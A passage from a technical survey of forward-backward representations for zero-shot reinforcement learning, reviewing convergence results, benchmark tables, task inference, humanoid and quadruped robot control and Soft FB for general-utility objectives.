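The requirement on dimension comes from handling every possible reward. If the user only wants to reach single states, far fewer dimensions can be enough. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of k positions, where the agent can step forward, step back or stay. Each position needs only two numbers, its coordinates on a circle, and Fᵀz becomes the cosine of the angle between the agent's next position and the goal. On a ring of 12, with the agent at 3 and the goal at 5, stepping forward scores 0.87, staying 0.5 and stepping back 0, so the agent steps forward. The policies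 are optimal for every goal, even though this F and B do not factorise any successor measure. Touati and Ollivier could not show that their training finds such low-dimensional solutions.

For general rewards, Zheng and colleagues prove that with too few dimensions the error in the predicted Q-values can be arbitrarily large. The two-state example illustrates their argument. Suppose B has two entries that record only the state, so that staying and going in state 1 both get (1,0), and state 2 gets (0,1). If the reward is 1 for staying and −1 for going, the average is z = (1/3 − 1/3, 0) = (0,0). The system then predicts a return of 0 for every action and has no basis for choosing, although staying forever earns 10 and going earns −1. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 raises the error in the prediction for staying from 10 to 10,000.

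This result is compatible with a bound in the original paper, which also grows with the reward, although Zheng and colleagues present the result as a problem for the bound. Touati and Ollivier prove that if FᵀB is within ε of the true ratio, on average over the data and for every starting pair, the policy's return is within 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) of the best, where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward.

The bound's more serious weakness is that it is rarely informative. With rewards between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ in return by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below 2/3. The true ratio averages 1/(1 − γ) over the data, so the typical error would have to be under 7 per cent of that average at γ = 0.9, and under 0.7 per cent at γ = 0.99. In the example with two-entry features, ε is at least 1.

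### Does training converge?

When a learner evaluates a fixed policy, each exact update shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous value. Such an update is called a γ-contraction, and repeating it always leads to the same answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update is not a γ-contraction, because it changes the policy along with the predictions.

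The proof applies the same rotation to F and B. In the simplest case, every entry in both changes sign. The products FᵀB stay the same, but Fᵀz changes sign, so the agent takes the action it previously ranked last. The next update uses this different policy to choose future actions, so it can turn two identical sets of predictions into two different ones, which a contraction cannot do.

This means the usual proof of convergence does not apply, though training may still converge. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open.

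They then tested convergence in an environment with three states and three actions. In the starting state, one action keeps the agent there, and each of the other two leads to a different state that the agent can't leave. They set d = 9, the number of state-action pairs, so that any failure could not be due to too few dimensions. They also computed the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples. After 100,000 training steps, FB's squared error in the successor ratios was stuck near 4 × 10⁻².

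For comparison, they trained a simplified method, one-step FB, which learns the successor measure of a single fixed policy. All of its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. However, its target is much easier because it has to fit only one unchanging table of nine rows and nine columns, while FB has to fit a different table for every z.

The right table also jumps whenever the best action changes. In the two-state example, the row for staying switches from (10, 0, 0) to (1, 0.9, 8.1) as soon as state 2 becomes the better state. A smooth network can only approximate a jump, which may account for much of FB's remaining error.

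Zheng and colleagues consider one measure directly comparable between the methods. It tests whether doubling a reward and adding 3 also doubles the predicted Q-values and adds 3 to them, as it should under their convention of scaling returns by 1 − γ. FB's error was about 10⁻⁴, and one-step FB's was 5 × 10⁻⁹. But this measure also favors the simpler one-step FB, because its prediction is F(s,a)ᵀz with an F that does not depend on z. Doubling z therefore doubles the prediction automatically, and the method only has to learn the response to the added constant.

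FB still did not converge with a different learning rate, softness of the action rule, network design or loss, or in a ring of five states. The failure is therefore not specific to one setting, at least in tiny environments. It also had only a mild effect on behaviour. The average divergence between FB's policy and the optimal one was about 0.01, which implies that their action probabilities differed by at most about 7 percentage points on average.

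### The one-step variant on ten benchmarks

One-step FB removes z from the inputs to F and takes the next action in the loss from the data instead of from π_z. The product F(s,a)ᵀz then estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy that collected the data. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. This performs one step of policy improvement over the data policy, but the result is not generally optimal.

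Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now or enter a room with two doors, one worth 10 and the other −10. If the data policy picks doors at random, the room is worth 0 on average under that policy. One-step FB therefore takes the 3, even though it would pick the door worth 10 if it were already in the room. A perfectly trained FB enters the room.

Despite this handicap, one-step FB did better than FB in eight of ten benchmark domains. The first four rows below cover simulated bodies, scored by return, with a maximum of 1,000 (250 for the Jaco arm). The others cover mazes for a four-legged robot and tasks for a robot arm, scored by success rate in per cent.

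| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Ratio | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 0.95 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 1.39 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 2.62 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 2.20 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 1.20 | 34 |
| Maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 0.69 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Scene with drawer and window | 6 | 8 | 1.33 | 19 |
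| One cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 1.17 | 11 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 1.23 | 4 |

Zheng and colleagues give the average improvement as 24 per cent in their abstract and as 1.4 times in their results. The 1.4 is the plain mean of the ten ratios in this table, 1.43 before rounding. None of the usual averages of these ratios gives 24 per cent, since the median is 1.28 and the geometric mean is 1.34. The 24 per cent may come from a different selection of tasks.

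Neither figure describes a typical domain well. The quadruped and the Jaco arm raise the mean, and the other eight domains average 1.18. The Jaco gain comes almost entirely from one of four tasks, reaching to the top left, where the score rose from 9 to 53. Moving one cube counts as a 50 per cent gain, although the rise was from 2 to 3 per cent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points.

One-step FB does worse than FB in the maze with teleporters and on the walker, where it is worse at standing and walking but better at flipping. Other methods that learn state features do far better than both versions on the walker and on the two arm tasks that don't use images. The benchmark is good evidence that FB's more ambitious objective often doesn't improve performance at this scale. It doesn't show that failed convergence is the reason, because nobody can compute the exact successor measures in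 these environments.

### Rewards outside the span of the features

When B has fewer dimensions than there are state-action pairs, some rewards cannot be written as a weighted sum of its entries, the learned features. If these features are orthonormal, z_R also gives the least-squares fit to r over the data, r̂ = Bᵀz_R. The part of r that the features cannot express has no influence on z_R. The agent therefore optimises r̂, a proxy reward that depends on the learned features as well as on the user's request.

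Least squares counts every sample equally, which works badly when the most important states are rare. Suppose a single feature equals 1 in an ordinary state, which makes up 90 per cent of the data, and −1 in a rare state, which makes up the rest. The reward is 1 in the ordinary state and 5 in the rare one. The fitted weight is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so r̂ is 0.4 in the ordinary state and −0.4 in the rare one. The agent will therefore seek the ordinary state and avoid the rare one, even though the rare one has the higher reward.

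Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this problem without retraining the model. They first bound the loss in value from optimising r̂ instead of r:

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖,

where Δr is the difference between the two rewards, measured at its largest, and ΔM is the difference between the visits of the two optimal policies, added up over all states. The loss is zero if the rewards match, but also if the rewards differ and the agent still goes to the same places. Least squares reduces only the reward error Δr, and it minimises the average error where the bound uses the largest. It ignores ΔM. The bound assumes that the model returns the truly optimal policy for r̂, so it leaves out all the errors in F discussed above.

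Nobody knows in advance where the optimal policy goes, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. They split the sample into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and adjust z by gradient descent on

log Σ exp(−r̂(s)) over G + log Σ exp(r̂(s)) over N + λ E[(r̂(s) − r̂_LS(s))²],

where r̂_LS is the least-squares fit. The first term raises the lowest predicted rewards in G, the second lowers the highest predictions in N, and the third keeps the result near the original fit.

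In the example with one feature, the first two terms add up to 2z plus a constant. If we leave out the step that rescales z to length one, the whole loss is lowest at z = 0.4 − 1/λ. With λ = 1, z is −0.6, so the rare state now has the higher predicted reward. With λ = 10, z is 0.3 and the order is still wrong. Tu and colleagues likewise found that a small λ suits sparse rewards and a large λ suits rewards spread over many states.

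On nine maze and robot-arm tasks, the adjustment raised FB's average success rate from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent. In a medium-sized maze it rose from 78 to 89 per cent, but in a large maze where the data contained only short stretches of each route, it fell from 52 to 46. With camera images as input, the average rose from 37.5 to 39.1. That gain came from two tasks, and success rates on the other seven fell slightly.

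The method also raised the return on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, using a version of FB regularised towards human motion. It takes about a second on one graphics card and does not run the agent, so it remains zero-shot. It averaged 35.1 per cent on the nine tasks across five kinds of features, against 28.7 per cent for least squares. Two methods that adjust z by running 20 episodes in the environment reached 20.8 and 27.7 per cent.

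These gains are small compared with the differences between implementations. In the large maze, Tu and colleagues' plain FB succeeds 52 per cent of the time, while Zheng and colleagues report 25 per cent for FB and 30 per cent for one-step FB. For moving one cube, FB succeeds 50 per cent of the time in Tu and colleagues' results and 2 per cent in Zheng and colleagues'. Both groups use the same benchmark suite, so details of training and tuning presumably matter more here than the choice between these variants.

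Adding dimensions can supply missing features, but it can also make least squares worse. Tu and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, d, for another feature-learning method, HILP, while keeping the number of reward samples fixed. Least squares succeeded 74 per cent of the time with 50 dimensions and 9 per cent with 500, probably because the fit has more weights to estimate from the same data. Their own method stayed between 79 and 88 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from a larger d for one-step FB, although Touati and Ollivier had found one in simpler environments.

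In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues follow earlier work in using a weighted average instead of a plain one. They multiply each sample's reward by a weight proportional to exp(τr), with τ = 10 for FB on the simulated bodies. A sample with reward 1 then counts about 300 times as much as one with reward 0.5, instead of twice as much. This helps the agent find the best states, but it nearly erases penalties. A sample with reward −1 gets about two billionths of the weight of a sample with reward 1, so penalizing a forbidden state would barely change z. This problem does not show up in the locomotion tasks, because their rewards run from 0 to 1.

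Tu and colleagues' method is less extreme, since it lowers the predicted reward of any forbidden state that the fit has made attractive. But it groups forbidden states with merely unrewarding ones, and only the term that ties z to the least-squares fit distinguishes the two.

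## Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero: steering humanoid bodies

Choosing a policy vector by formula works only if training has produced useful policies to choose from. This is hard with a humanoid body because most sequences of joint commands end in a fall, so an agent that explores at random experiences little else. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) uses recordings of human movement to guide the training. The algorithm is FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation), and Meta Motivo is the simulated humanoid trained with it.

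### From a motion clip to a policy vector

A motion-capture clip records the positions of a person's body over time. It contains no joint commands and needs no label. FB-CPR turns a clip of n states into a vector by averaging the backward features over it:

z = (1/n) Σ B(sₜ).

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues derived this rule from the reward formula in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024). Suppose each state's reward is its share of the clip divided by its share of the training data, so that a state making up 10 per cent of the clip and 1 per cent of the data has a reward of 10. The data shares then cancel in the formula, leaving the average of B over the clip. Computing the vector takes under five seconds, while one of the conventional imitation methods they tested needed seven hours per demonstration.

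However, maximising this reward does not necessarily reproduce the clip. If half the clip shows a pose with a reward of 10 and the other half shows a pose with a reward of 5, the best policy holds the higher-reward pose for as long as it can.

The average also ignores the order of the states. Sitting down and standing up pass through the same poses in opposite order, so their vectors differ only because each state includes velocities. FB-CPR loses little information about order in training, because it cuts the clips into snippets of eight states, about a quarter of a second each.

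### Pulling each policy towards its clip

To make the policies resemble the clips, FB-CPR trains a discriminator, a network that receives a state s and a vector z and estimates whether the pair came from a clip or from a policy. The clip pairs combine a recorded state with the vector of its own snippet, and the policy pairs combine z with a state that π_z visited. The estimate D(s,z) lies between 0 and 1, and the policy receives the reward

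log [D / (1 − D)].

For a perfect discriminator, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's frequency in the clips and its frequency under the policies. A pair that is four times as common in the clips has a D of 0.8 and a reward of 1.39, while one that is a quarter as common has a reward of −1.39. Up to a constant factor, the expected discounted sum of these rewards is minus the KL divergence from the policies' distribution to that of the clips, so ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce the divergence.

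A critic Q learns to predict the discriminator's future rewards, and the policy is trained to choose actions that maximise

F(s,a,z)ᵀz + αQ(s,a,z).

The first term is FB's usual objective. The second favours states that people visit in similar clips, and α sets its weight.

The discriminator takes both z and s as input, so it compares each policy with similar clips, whereas the occupancy loss in policy compression matches only averages over several policies. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed z from the discriminator's input, motion tracking got worse but scores on reward tasks stayed similar.

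Tirinzoni and colleagues take 60 per cent of the training vectors from snippets, 20 per cent from states the agent has reached, and 20 per cent at random. Vectors in the last two groups usually match no clip exactly, so the discriminator has to generalise from clips with similar vectors. It therefore pulls the agent towards human movement even when the requested behaviour is unlike any human movement, whether or not that helps.

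### One model, three kinds of request

Meta Motivo controls a simulated body with 24 rigid parts by sending it 69 joint commands 30 times a second. The motion data are 8,902 clips, about 29 hours in total, from a public collection called AMASS. The researchers removed clips in which people handle or step on objects. During training, the agent ran its own policies for 30 million steps, or about 278 hours of simulated movement.

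A user can steer the trained model in three ways. For a reward, the program scores 100,000 stored states and averages their B vectors, giving more weight to states with high rewards, as described above. For a goal pose g, with all velocities set to zero, the vector is B(g). To track a motion, the program computes a new vector at every step from the next few frames.

Because B takes only the state as input, a vector cannot encode a preference about joint commands. Many of the test rewards penalize large commands, but Tirinzoni and colleagues note that this penalty has no effect on the vector. They rely on the human clips to discourage violent movement, and a user who wants gentler movement than the training produced cannot get it by penalizing large commands.

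### Scores against agents trained for one task

The tests cover 45 rewards, 50 goal poses and 990 motions held out from training. For comparison, Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a separate agent for each reward, pose or motion, and used the best algorithm's score on each measure.

| Request and measure | Meta Motivo | Single-task agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: average return (at most 300) | 152 | 250 |
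| Goal: share of attempts that reach the pose | 48% | 98% |
| Goal: closeness to the pose over the episode (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Motion: share tracked closely from start to finish | 83% | 94% |
| Motion: distance between the states visited (lower is better) | 1.39 | 1.09 |

They report that the model reaches 73.4 per cent of the single-task agents' performance overall. That figure averages seven scores, four of which are for tracking, the model's strongest area. Giving rewards, goals and tracking equal weight lowers it to about 68 per cent.

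The model's performance on reward tasks depends heavily on the movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues report 89 per cent of the single-task return for standing and 87 per cent for walking and running, but 57 per cent for raising the arms, 40 per cent for rotating and 16 per cent for a handstand. The model scores 90 per cent for holding a face-down crawling posture but 8 per cent for crawling quickly in it. On goal poses, it reached a T-pose every time but never came within the required distance of the sitting or push-up poses.

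### The cost of staying near human motion

Fifty people compared videos of Meta Motivo with videos of agents trained for each task with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On reward tasks, they found Meta Motivo more natural in 83.5 per cent of comparisons and TD3 in 4.2 per cent. On goal poses, the figures were 69.1 and 6.0 per cent.

The raters also judged whether each agent had done what the task described. For goals, they judged TD3 successful in 87 per cent of cases and Meta Motivo in 54, consistent with TD3's better automatic scores. For rewards, they judged Meta Motivo successful in 63 per cent of cases and TD3 in 50, although TD3's average return was 65 per cent higher. The rewards are evidently imperfect proxies for the tasks. The jumping reward, for example, depends only on head height and upward speed. The human clips supply some of what such a reward leaves out,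 so Meta Motivo is better at the intended task than its lower return suggests.

Meta Motivo does fall short on goal poses, but human likeness may not be the main cause. Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained Goal-TD3, a single agent for all goals that has no discriminator. It reached 44 per cent of the poses, slightly fewer than Meta Motivo, and failed on the same sitting and push-up poses. One network may struggle to learn so many goals, especially if the clips contain few examples of them. Enlarging Meta Motivo from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised its success on goals from 48 to 66 per cent and its average return from 152 to 180. Network size therefore explains part of the shortfall that seems to come from staying close to human motion.

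The restriction matters more for tasks that people rarely perform or that suit a robot's body better than a human's. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the model performs poorly on movements unlike those in its motion data, particularly movements on the ground, and that it sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. It also cannot perceive its surroundings, so it cannot avoid a person or pick up a cup.

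### From simulation to a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. They trained it entirely in simulation, using 40 long motion recordings fitted to the robot's body.

A simulator provides the full state of the body, but the robot can measure only its joint positions and velocities, the rotation of its pelvis and the direction of gravity. The policy therefore receives only these measurements, plus the last four steps (0.08 seconds) of measurements and actions. F, B and the critics still receive the full simulated state, since the robot does not use them while operating.

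The simulator also varies the body and its surroundings so that the policy does not depend on one set of dynamics. It changes the mass of each body part by up to 5 per cent, shifts the torso's centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres, varies friction, adds sensor noise and pushes the robot. About three in ten training episodes start from a fall. The falls and pushes give the policy practice in states it would otherwise reach only by accident, where its occupancy measure would not determine its behaviour.

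Physical limits enter through a third term in the policy's objective:

F(s,a,z)ᵀz + 0.05 Q_D + 0.02 Q_R.

Q_D is the critic for human likeness, and Q_R predicts future penalties for behaviour that could damage or destabilise the robot. Approaching joint limits has the largest penalty weight (10), followed by rolling the ankles (4), slipping feet (2), contact between body parts (1), badly oriented feet (0.4) and abrupt changes of command (0.1).

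These penalties are soft, so the policy can still incur them if the requested behavior earns enough reward. The user cannot adjust them at test time, unlike the explicit cost limits discussed later. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 does not override them either, provided the program rescales every policy vector to the same length, as it does for clip vectors in training.

Li, Luo and colleagues found that removing the penalties barely changed the simulated scores and sometimes improved them. On the real robot, the same change made the policy highly unstable. The policy used large commands that the simulator did not model accurately, and the robot placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. Simulated returns therefore could not show which policy was safe to run.

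### What the robot did

One trained model controlled the robot in all the zero-shot tests. The robot tracked walking, dancing, fighting and sports movements, including some reconstructed from ordinary video. It moved through a series of goal poses and settled near the closest achievable posture when a pose was impossible. Rewards made it walk at requested velocities, raise its wrists, crouch and sit, and adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. After people kicked it, shoved it or pulled it to the ground, it recovered and returned to the requested pose.

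This is good evidence that one network can produce many behaviours on real hardware. But Li, Luo and colleagues mostly describe selected demonstrations, without success rates for rewards or poses. They call the recoveries gentle and safe but don't report contact forces or how often the robot fell.

Li, Luo and colleagues measured tracking error on six motions. The errors average about 1.15 on the robot (the paper prints 1.14) and 0.80 in simulation, so they are over 40 per cent larger on the robot. The paper describes them as slightly larger and gives the difference as 0.0117 radians per joint, apparently by dividing by 29, the number of joints. However, the error is the length of a vector with 29 entries, which grows with the square root of the number of joints when all are equally wrong. Dividing by √29 gives a typical error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation,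 a difference of 0.06 radians. Some of this difference comes from starting the robot in an arbitrary pose.

The same reward can also produce different policies. The formula uses a random sample of stored states, so each calculation gives a slightly different vector. In simulation, a few of the vectors for standing still performed very badly. On the robot, different samples for the same arm-raising reward produced visibly different behaviours, which Li, Luo and colleagues present as useful diversity. A user who needs predictable behaviour can test one vector and reuse it instead of recalculating it for each run.

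The clearest zero-shot failure came when the robot had to stand on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight fixed to its torso. With the original vector, it became unstable and hit its surroundings within five seconds. The load was well outside the training range, because training changed mass by at most 5 per cent, and 4 kilograms is 5 per cent of an 80-kilogram torso.

To fix this, Li, Luo and colleagues searched for a better vector with the cross-entropy method, which tries many vectors, keeps the best, and samples new ones around them. The search rewarded keeping the right foot off the ground and penalised the same physical problems as training had. The robot balanced for over 15 seconds with the new vector and unchanged network weights. Searching over a sequence of vectors reduced the tracking error by about 29 per cent for a leap on a surface with different friction.

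The network could therefore already balance with the weight, but the goal formula did not give the right vector. Searching for that vector is test-time steering, but it is not zero-shot because it needs new trials. The trials run in a simulator, so someone must first know what has changed and model it.

### When the dynamics change

The payload failure illustrates the earlier point that an occupancy measure holds only for the dynamics it was computed in. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) shows that adding data from other dynamics does not solve this if the model cannot infer which dynamics apply.

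Suppose an agent stands between two doors, and reaching the goal behind them gives a reward of 10. Only the left door opens in half of the training environments, and only the right door opens in the other half. A long detour gives a reward of 6 in both. A model trained on the mixture predicts an average return of 5 for each door, so the agent always takes the detour, although it would get 10 if it knew which door was open. The model's predictions are correct on average but describe neither environment. Changing the policy vector does not help, because it encodes the reward and contains no information about the doors.

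Bobrin and colleagues' first remedy, Belief-FB, trains a transformer to summarise a short run in the current environment as a context vector. F receives this vector alongside z, so it can make different predictions for different dynamics. Their second, Rotation-FB, also samples z during training from a region around the context vector, which gives each kind of dynamics its own part of the latent space.

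They tested these methods on dynamics absent from training. The table also includes a version of FB that receives a label identifying each training environment. The ant's scores are returns, and higher is better for every score in the table.

| Environment and what changes | FB | FB with labels | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: walls and doors | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
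| Point-mass maze: walls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four-legged ant: wind direction | 250 | 50 | 550 | 640 |
| Robot-arm scene: friction | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The labelled version did very well on its training environments, scoring at least 0.90 in the three environments other than the ant, but it failed on new ones. This supports the explanation that plain FB confuses different dynamics, since labels removed the confusion wherever they applied. It also shows why a context vector has to describe the dynamics instead of naming a known environment.

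Bobrin and colleagues call their methods zero-shot, but under the definition used here they are fast adaptation, because the agent first has to act randomly in the new environment. Performance was poor when the encoder received less than one full episode of 100 steps. Random actions are harmless in a small maze but could make a humanoid fall before it has learned anything about its load. BFM-Zero avoids this exploration phase by using 0.08 seconds of history, but that may be too short to reveal some changes.

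### A quadruped without motion data

In Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero, human motion clips guide exploration towards useful states and make the resulting behaviour look natural. Large collections of motion data do not exist for four-legged robots, so *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) uses other methods to achieve both on the Unitree Go2, which has 12 joints.

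When the researchers trained plain FB from its own experience with randomly chosen vectors, the robot kept repeating a narrow range of behaviour and dragged its feet. Adding a critic that penalised bad gaits reduced the dragging but made exploration worse. The researchers suspect the critic favoured standing still.

Their method, FB-MEBE, keeps the gait critic and sends the robot towards rarely visited states. It estimates the density at each stored state and chooses goals with probability proportional to that density to the power −2, so a state in a region one tenth as dense is 100 times as likely to be chosen. The robot uses the vector B(s) of a state chosen this way for four fifths of its exploration and random vectors for the rest.

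In simulation, FB-MEBE had the best average score on 17 velocity tasks and roughly matched the best alternative on orientation tasks. It did particularly well at high speeds and steep angles. At small angles it did worse than plain exploration with the gait critic, probably because it spent more of its training on extreme postures. Hu and colleagues measured rarity only by velocity for the velocity tasks and only by body orientation for the orientation tasks. So although the training used no task rewards, it did use knowledge of what users would later request.

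The policies then ran on the physical robot without further training. An operator used a joystick to set velocity, body angle and height, and the robot could combine commands, such as walking forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees. Hu and colleagues report stable movement without noticeable slipping, but give no scores for the hardware tests. The tests show that rewards can steer a robot without human demonstrations, but they do not measure how accurately it follows commands or how it copes with a changed load.

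## Soft forward-backward: searching for policies that meet other objectives

FB can handle only requests that it can turn into a reward, so its objective is always a weighted sum of the entries of the occupancy measure. Some reasonable objectives are not weighted sums. In February 2026, Bagatella and colleagues proposed soft forward-backward representations (Soft FB) for these. Soft FB learns stochastic policies as well as deterministic ones, then searches its policy vectors for one that suits the objective.

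### Requests that no reward expresses

A general utility is an objective f(d) that can be any differentiable function of the occupancy measure d. In the two-state example, where the agent leaves A for B with probability p at each step, d(A) ranges from 1 if the agent always stays to 0.1 if it leaves at once.

Suppose the user wants the agent to visit both states evenly, perhaps to collect varied data. Evenness is usually measured by the entropy, −Σ d(s) log d(s). It is 0 for always staying and 0.33 for leaving at once, and it peaks at 0.69 when d(A) = 0.5, which requires p = 1/9. No reward function makes this policy the only optimal one. Staying forever is best if the reward in A is high enough, and leaving at once is best if the reward in B is high enough. At the threshold between these cases, all policies are equally good.

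The user may also want to match a demonstrator's distribution by minimising the KL divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator leaves with probability 0.5, only p = 0.5 gives a perfect match. FB's reward for motion clips does not guarantee such a match.

A third kind of objective maximises a reward under a constraint. Suppose each step in A gives a reward of 1, but the agent may spend at most half of its discounted time there. Always staying violates the constraint. Leaving at once satisfies it, but the agent then spends only a tenth of its discounted time in A. Leaving with probability p = 1/9 at each step brings this to exactly half.

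Ordinary reinforcement learning solves a task by working backwards from the value of each later state. Zhang (2020) points out in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that this doesn't work for the objectives in this section, because the value of visiting a state depends on where else the policy goes. For example, visiting a rare state adds more to the entropy than visiting a common one. Zhang instead derives a way to improve the policy directly. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) extend this approach to large environments in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* by fitting a model of the occupancy measure during training. These methods optimise one objective at a time, whereas Soft FB trains once for all of them.

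### How deterministic policies miss the best answer

Every ordinary reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so FB can optimize these rewards without learning random policies. Bagatella and colleagues illustrate this in an environment with one state and two actions. The policy vector z consists of the rewards for the two actions, and the policy always takes the action with the larger reward.

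This family meets all of FB's conditions. For example, with γ = 0.9 and z = (2, 1), the policy always takes the first action, and its normalised return is 2. Starting with the second action and then following the policy gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, so the policy chooses the best action by its own estimates. The same check works for every z.

If the user asks for both actions to be equally common, every policy in the family scores an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, whereas choosing at random scores 0.69. When the two rewards are exactly equal, FB's rule permits a random choice, but training does not favour it. In a trained example, Bagatella and colleagues found that FB's policies were nearly deterministic for all the vectors they inspected.

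### Randomness as part of the objective

Soft FB adds the entropy of the policy's action choices to the reward at each step. The best policy then gives every action some probability, with more for actions that lead to higher returns. In the one-state environment, the probabilities are proportional to e^r, where r is the action's reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy takes the first action 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by nine raises this to 99.99 per cent, whereas in standard FB it would not change the policy.

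The size of the reward therefore controls randomness, but a search cannot cover vectors of unlimited length. Bagatella and colleagues shrink each vector to

z′ = z / (1 + ‖z‖),

which has a length between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises F(s,a,z′)ᵀz′ plus (1 − ‖z′‖) times its expected future entropy, which a separate critic estimates. A vector of length 0 contains no reward, so its policy is uniformly random. As the length approaches 1, the entropy term vanishes and the policy becomes deterministic. A figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and the measurements agree with the text.

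The measurements come from tasks with simulated bodies and ordinary rewards. Bagatella and colleagues used FB's formula to compute a vector for each task, then changed only the vector's length.

| Vector length | Walker return | Quadruped return | Maze return | Quadruped action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 171 | 0 | 29.8 |
| 0.25 | 622 | 681 | 224 | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 688 | 696 | 350 | 20.3 |
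| 0.75 | 698 | 687 | 472 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 702 | 668 | 522 | 7.1 |

Randomness lowers the walker's return only slightly. At a length of 0.25, the walker keeps 89 per cent of its full return, while the maze agent keeps 43 per cent. With little or no randomness, Soft FB matches standard FB on these tasks and beats it on the quadruped, so learning the wider family did not make ordinary steering worse.

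### A theorem about existence

The main theorem states that for any differentiable utility f and any ε > 0, some vector in Soft FB's family gives a policy whose utility is within ε of the best possible.

The proof shows that the family contains every policy that gives each action some probability. If the reward is log π(a|s) for such a policy π, the reward plus entropy of any other policy equals minus the sum of its divergences from π, so π maximizes reward plus entropy. Mixing the policy that is best for f with a small share α of random actions therefore puts it in the family. By a standard bound, the mixing changes the occupancy measure by at most 2α/(1 − γ) in total, so a small α changes f only slightly.

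This proves that a good vector exists, but not that a search will find it. The proof builds the vector from the best policy, which the user does not have. It also assumes an exact factorisation, as FB's optimality theorem does. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge both points and expect a narrower set of policies in practice.

Hard safety limits fit the theorem poorly, because a score that drops abruptly when the policy crosses a limit is not differentiable there. If the agent must never enter B, for example, no policy in the proof can guarantee this, because each one gives every action some probability. Even with p = 0.001, the agent spends 0.9 per cent of its discounted time in B. The theorem does apply if a smooth penalty replaces the limit, but small breaches are then acceptable.

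### Testing 1,024 vectors without running them

At test time, the program draws 1,024 vectors at random, estimates the occupancy measure of each vector's policy, computes f from the estimate and keeps the policy with the best result. Unlike the gradient search on HalfCheetah, this method doesn't need a return regressor for each objective. The user can choose any formula for f that can be evaluated on a sample of states and actions.

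The search is zero-shot because it does not train anything or run a policy in the environment, but it does not meet the stricter standard of instant extraction that Di Ventura and colleagues proposed.

In one of their two methods for estimating occupancy, Bagatella and colleagues resample stored states in proportion to the visit ratios that F and B already provide. This method needs nothing extra, but the ratios are often inaccurate.

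The other trains a separate generative model that produces samples of the states a policy will visit, using a method from *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025). The training target is the recorded next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state that an earlier copy of the model generates from that next state. Under ideal training, repeating this leads to the true occupancy measure without having to run the policy. The best version learns from the intermediate steps of the earlier copy's predictions as well as their end points. With γ = 0.99, this reduced the squared error in value estimates by a factor of 1.7 to 41 across four domains.

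How the search draws its vectors also affects which policies it tests. The vectors have 50 entries, and nearly all the volume of a 50-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If the search draws them uniformly by volume, only about five of the 1,024 vectors will be shorter than 0.9, so it will test very few of the more random policies. Drawing the length separately would cover those policies better.

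### Seven objectives in a toy environment

In the first tests, the agent's first action picks a point on a plane, and the agent then stays there. Bagatella and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 is roughly the best possible and averaged them over three training runs with different random seeds. "Generative" marks the versions that estimate occupancy with the separate model.

| Objective | FB | FB, generative | Soft FB | Soft FB, generative |
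|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching a deterministic expert | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Matching a random expert | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Visiting states evenly | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.52 |
| Worst case of two rewards | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

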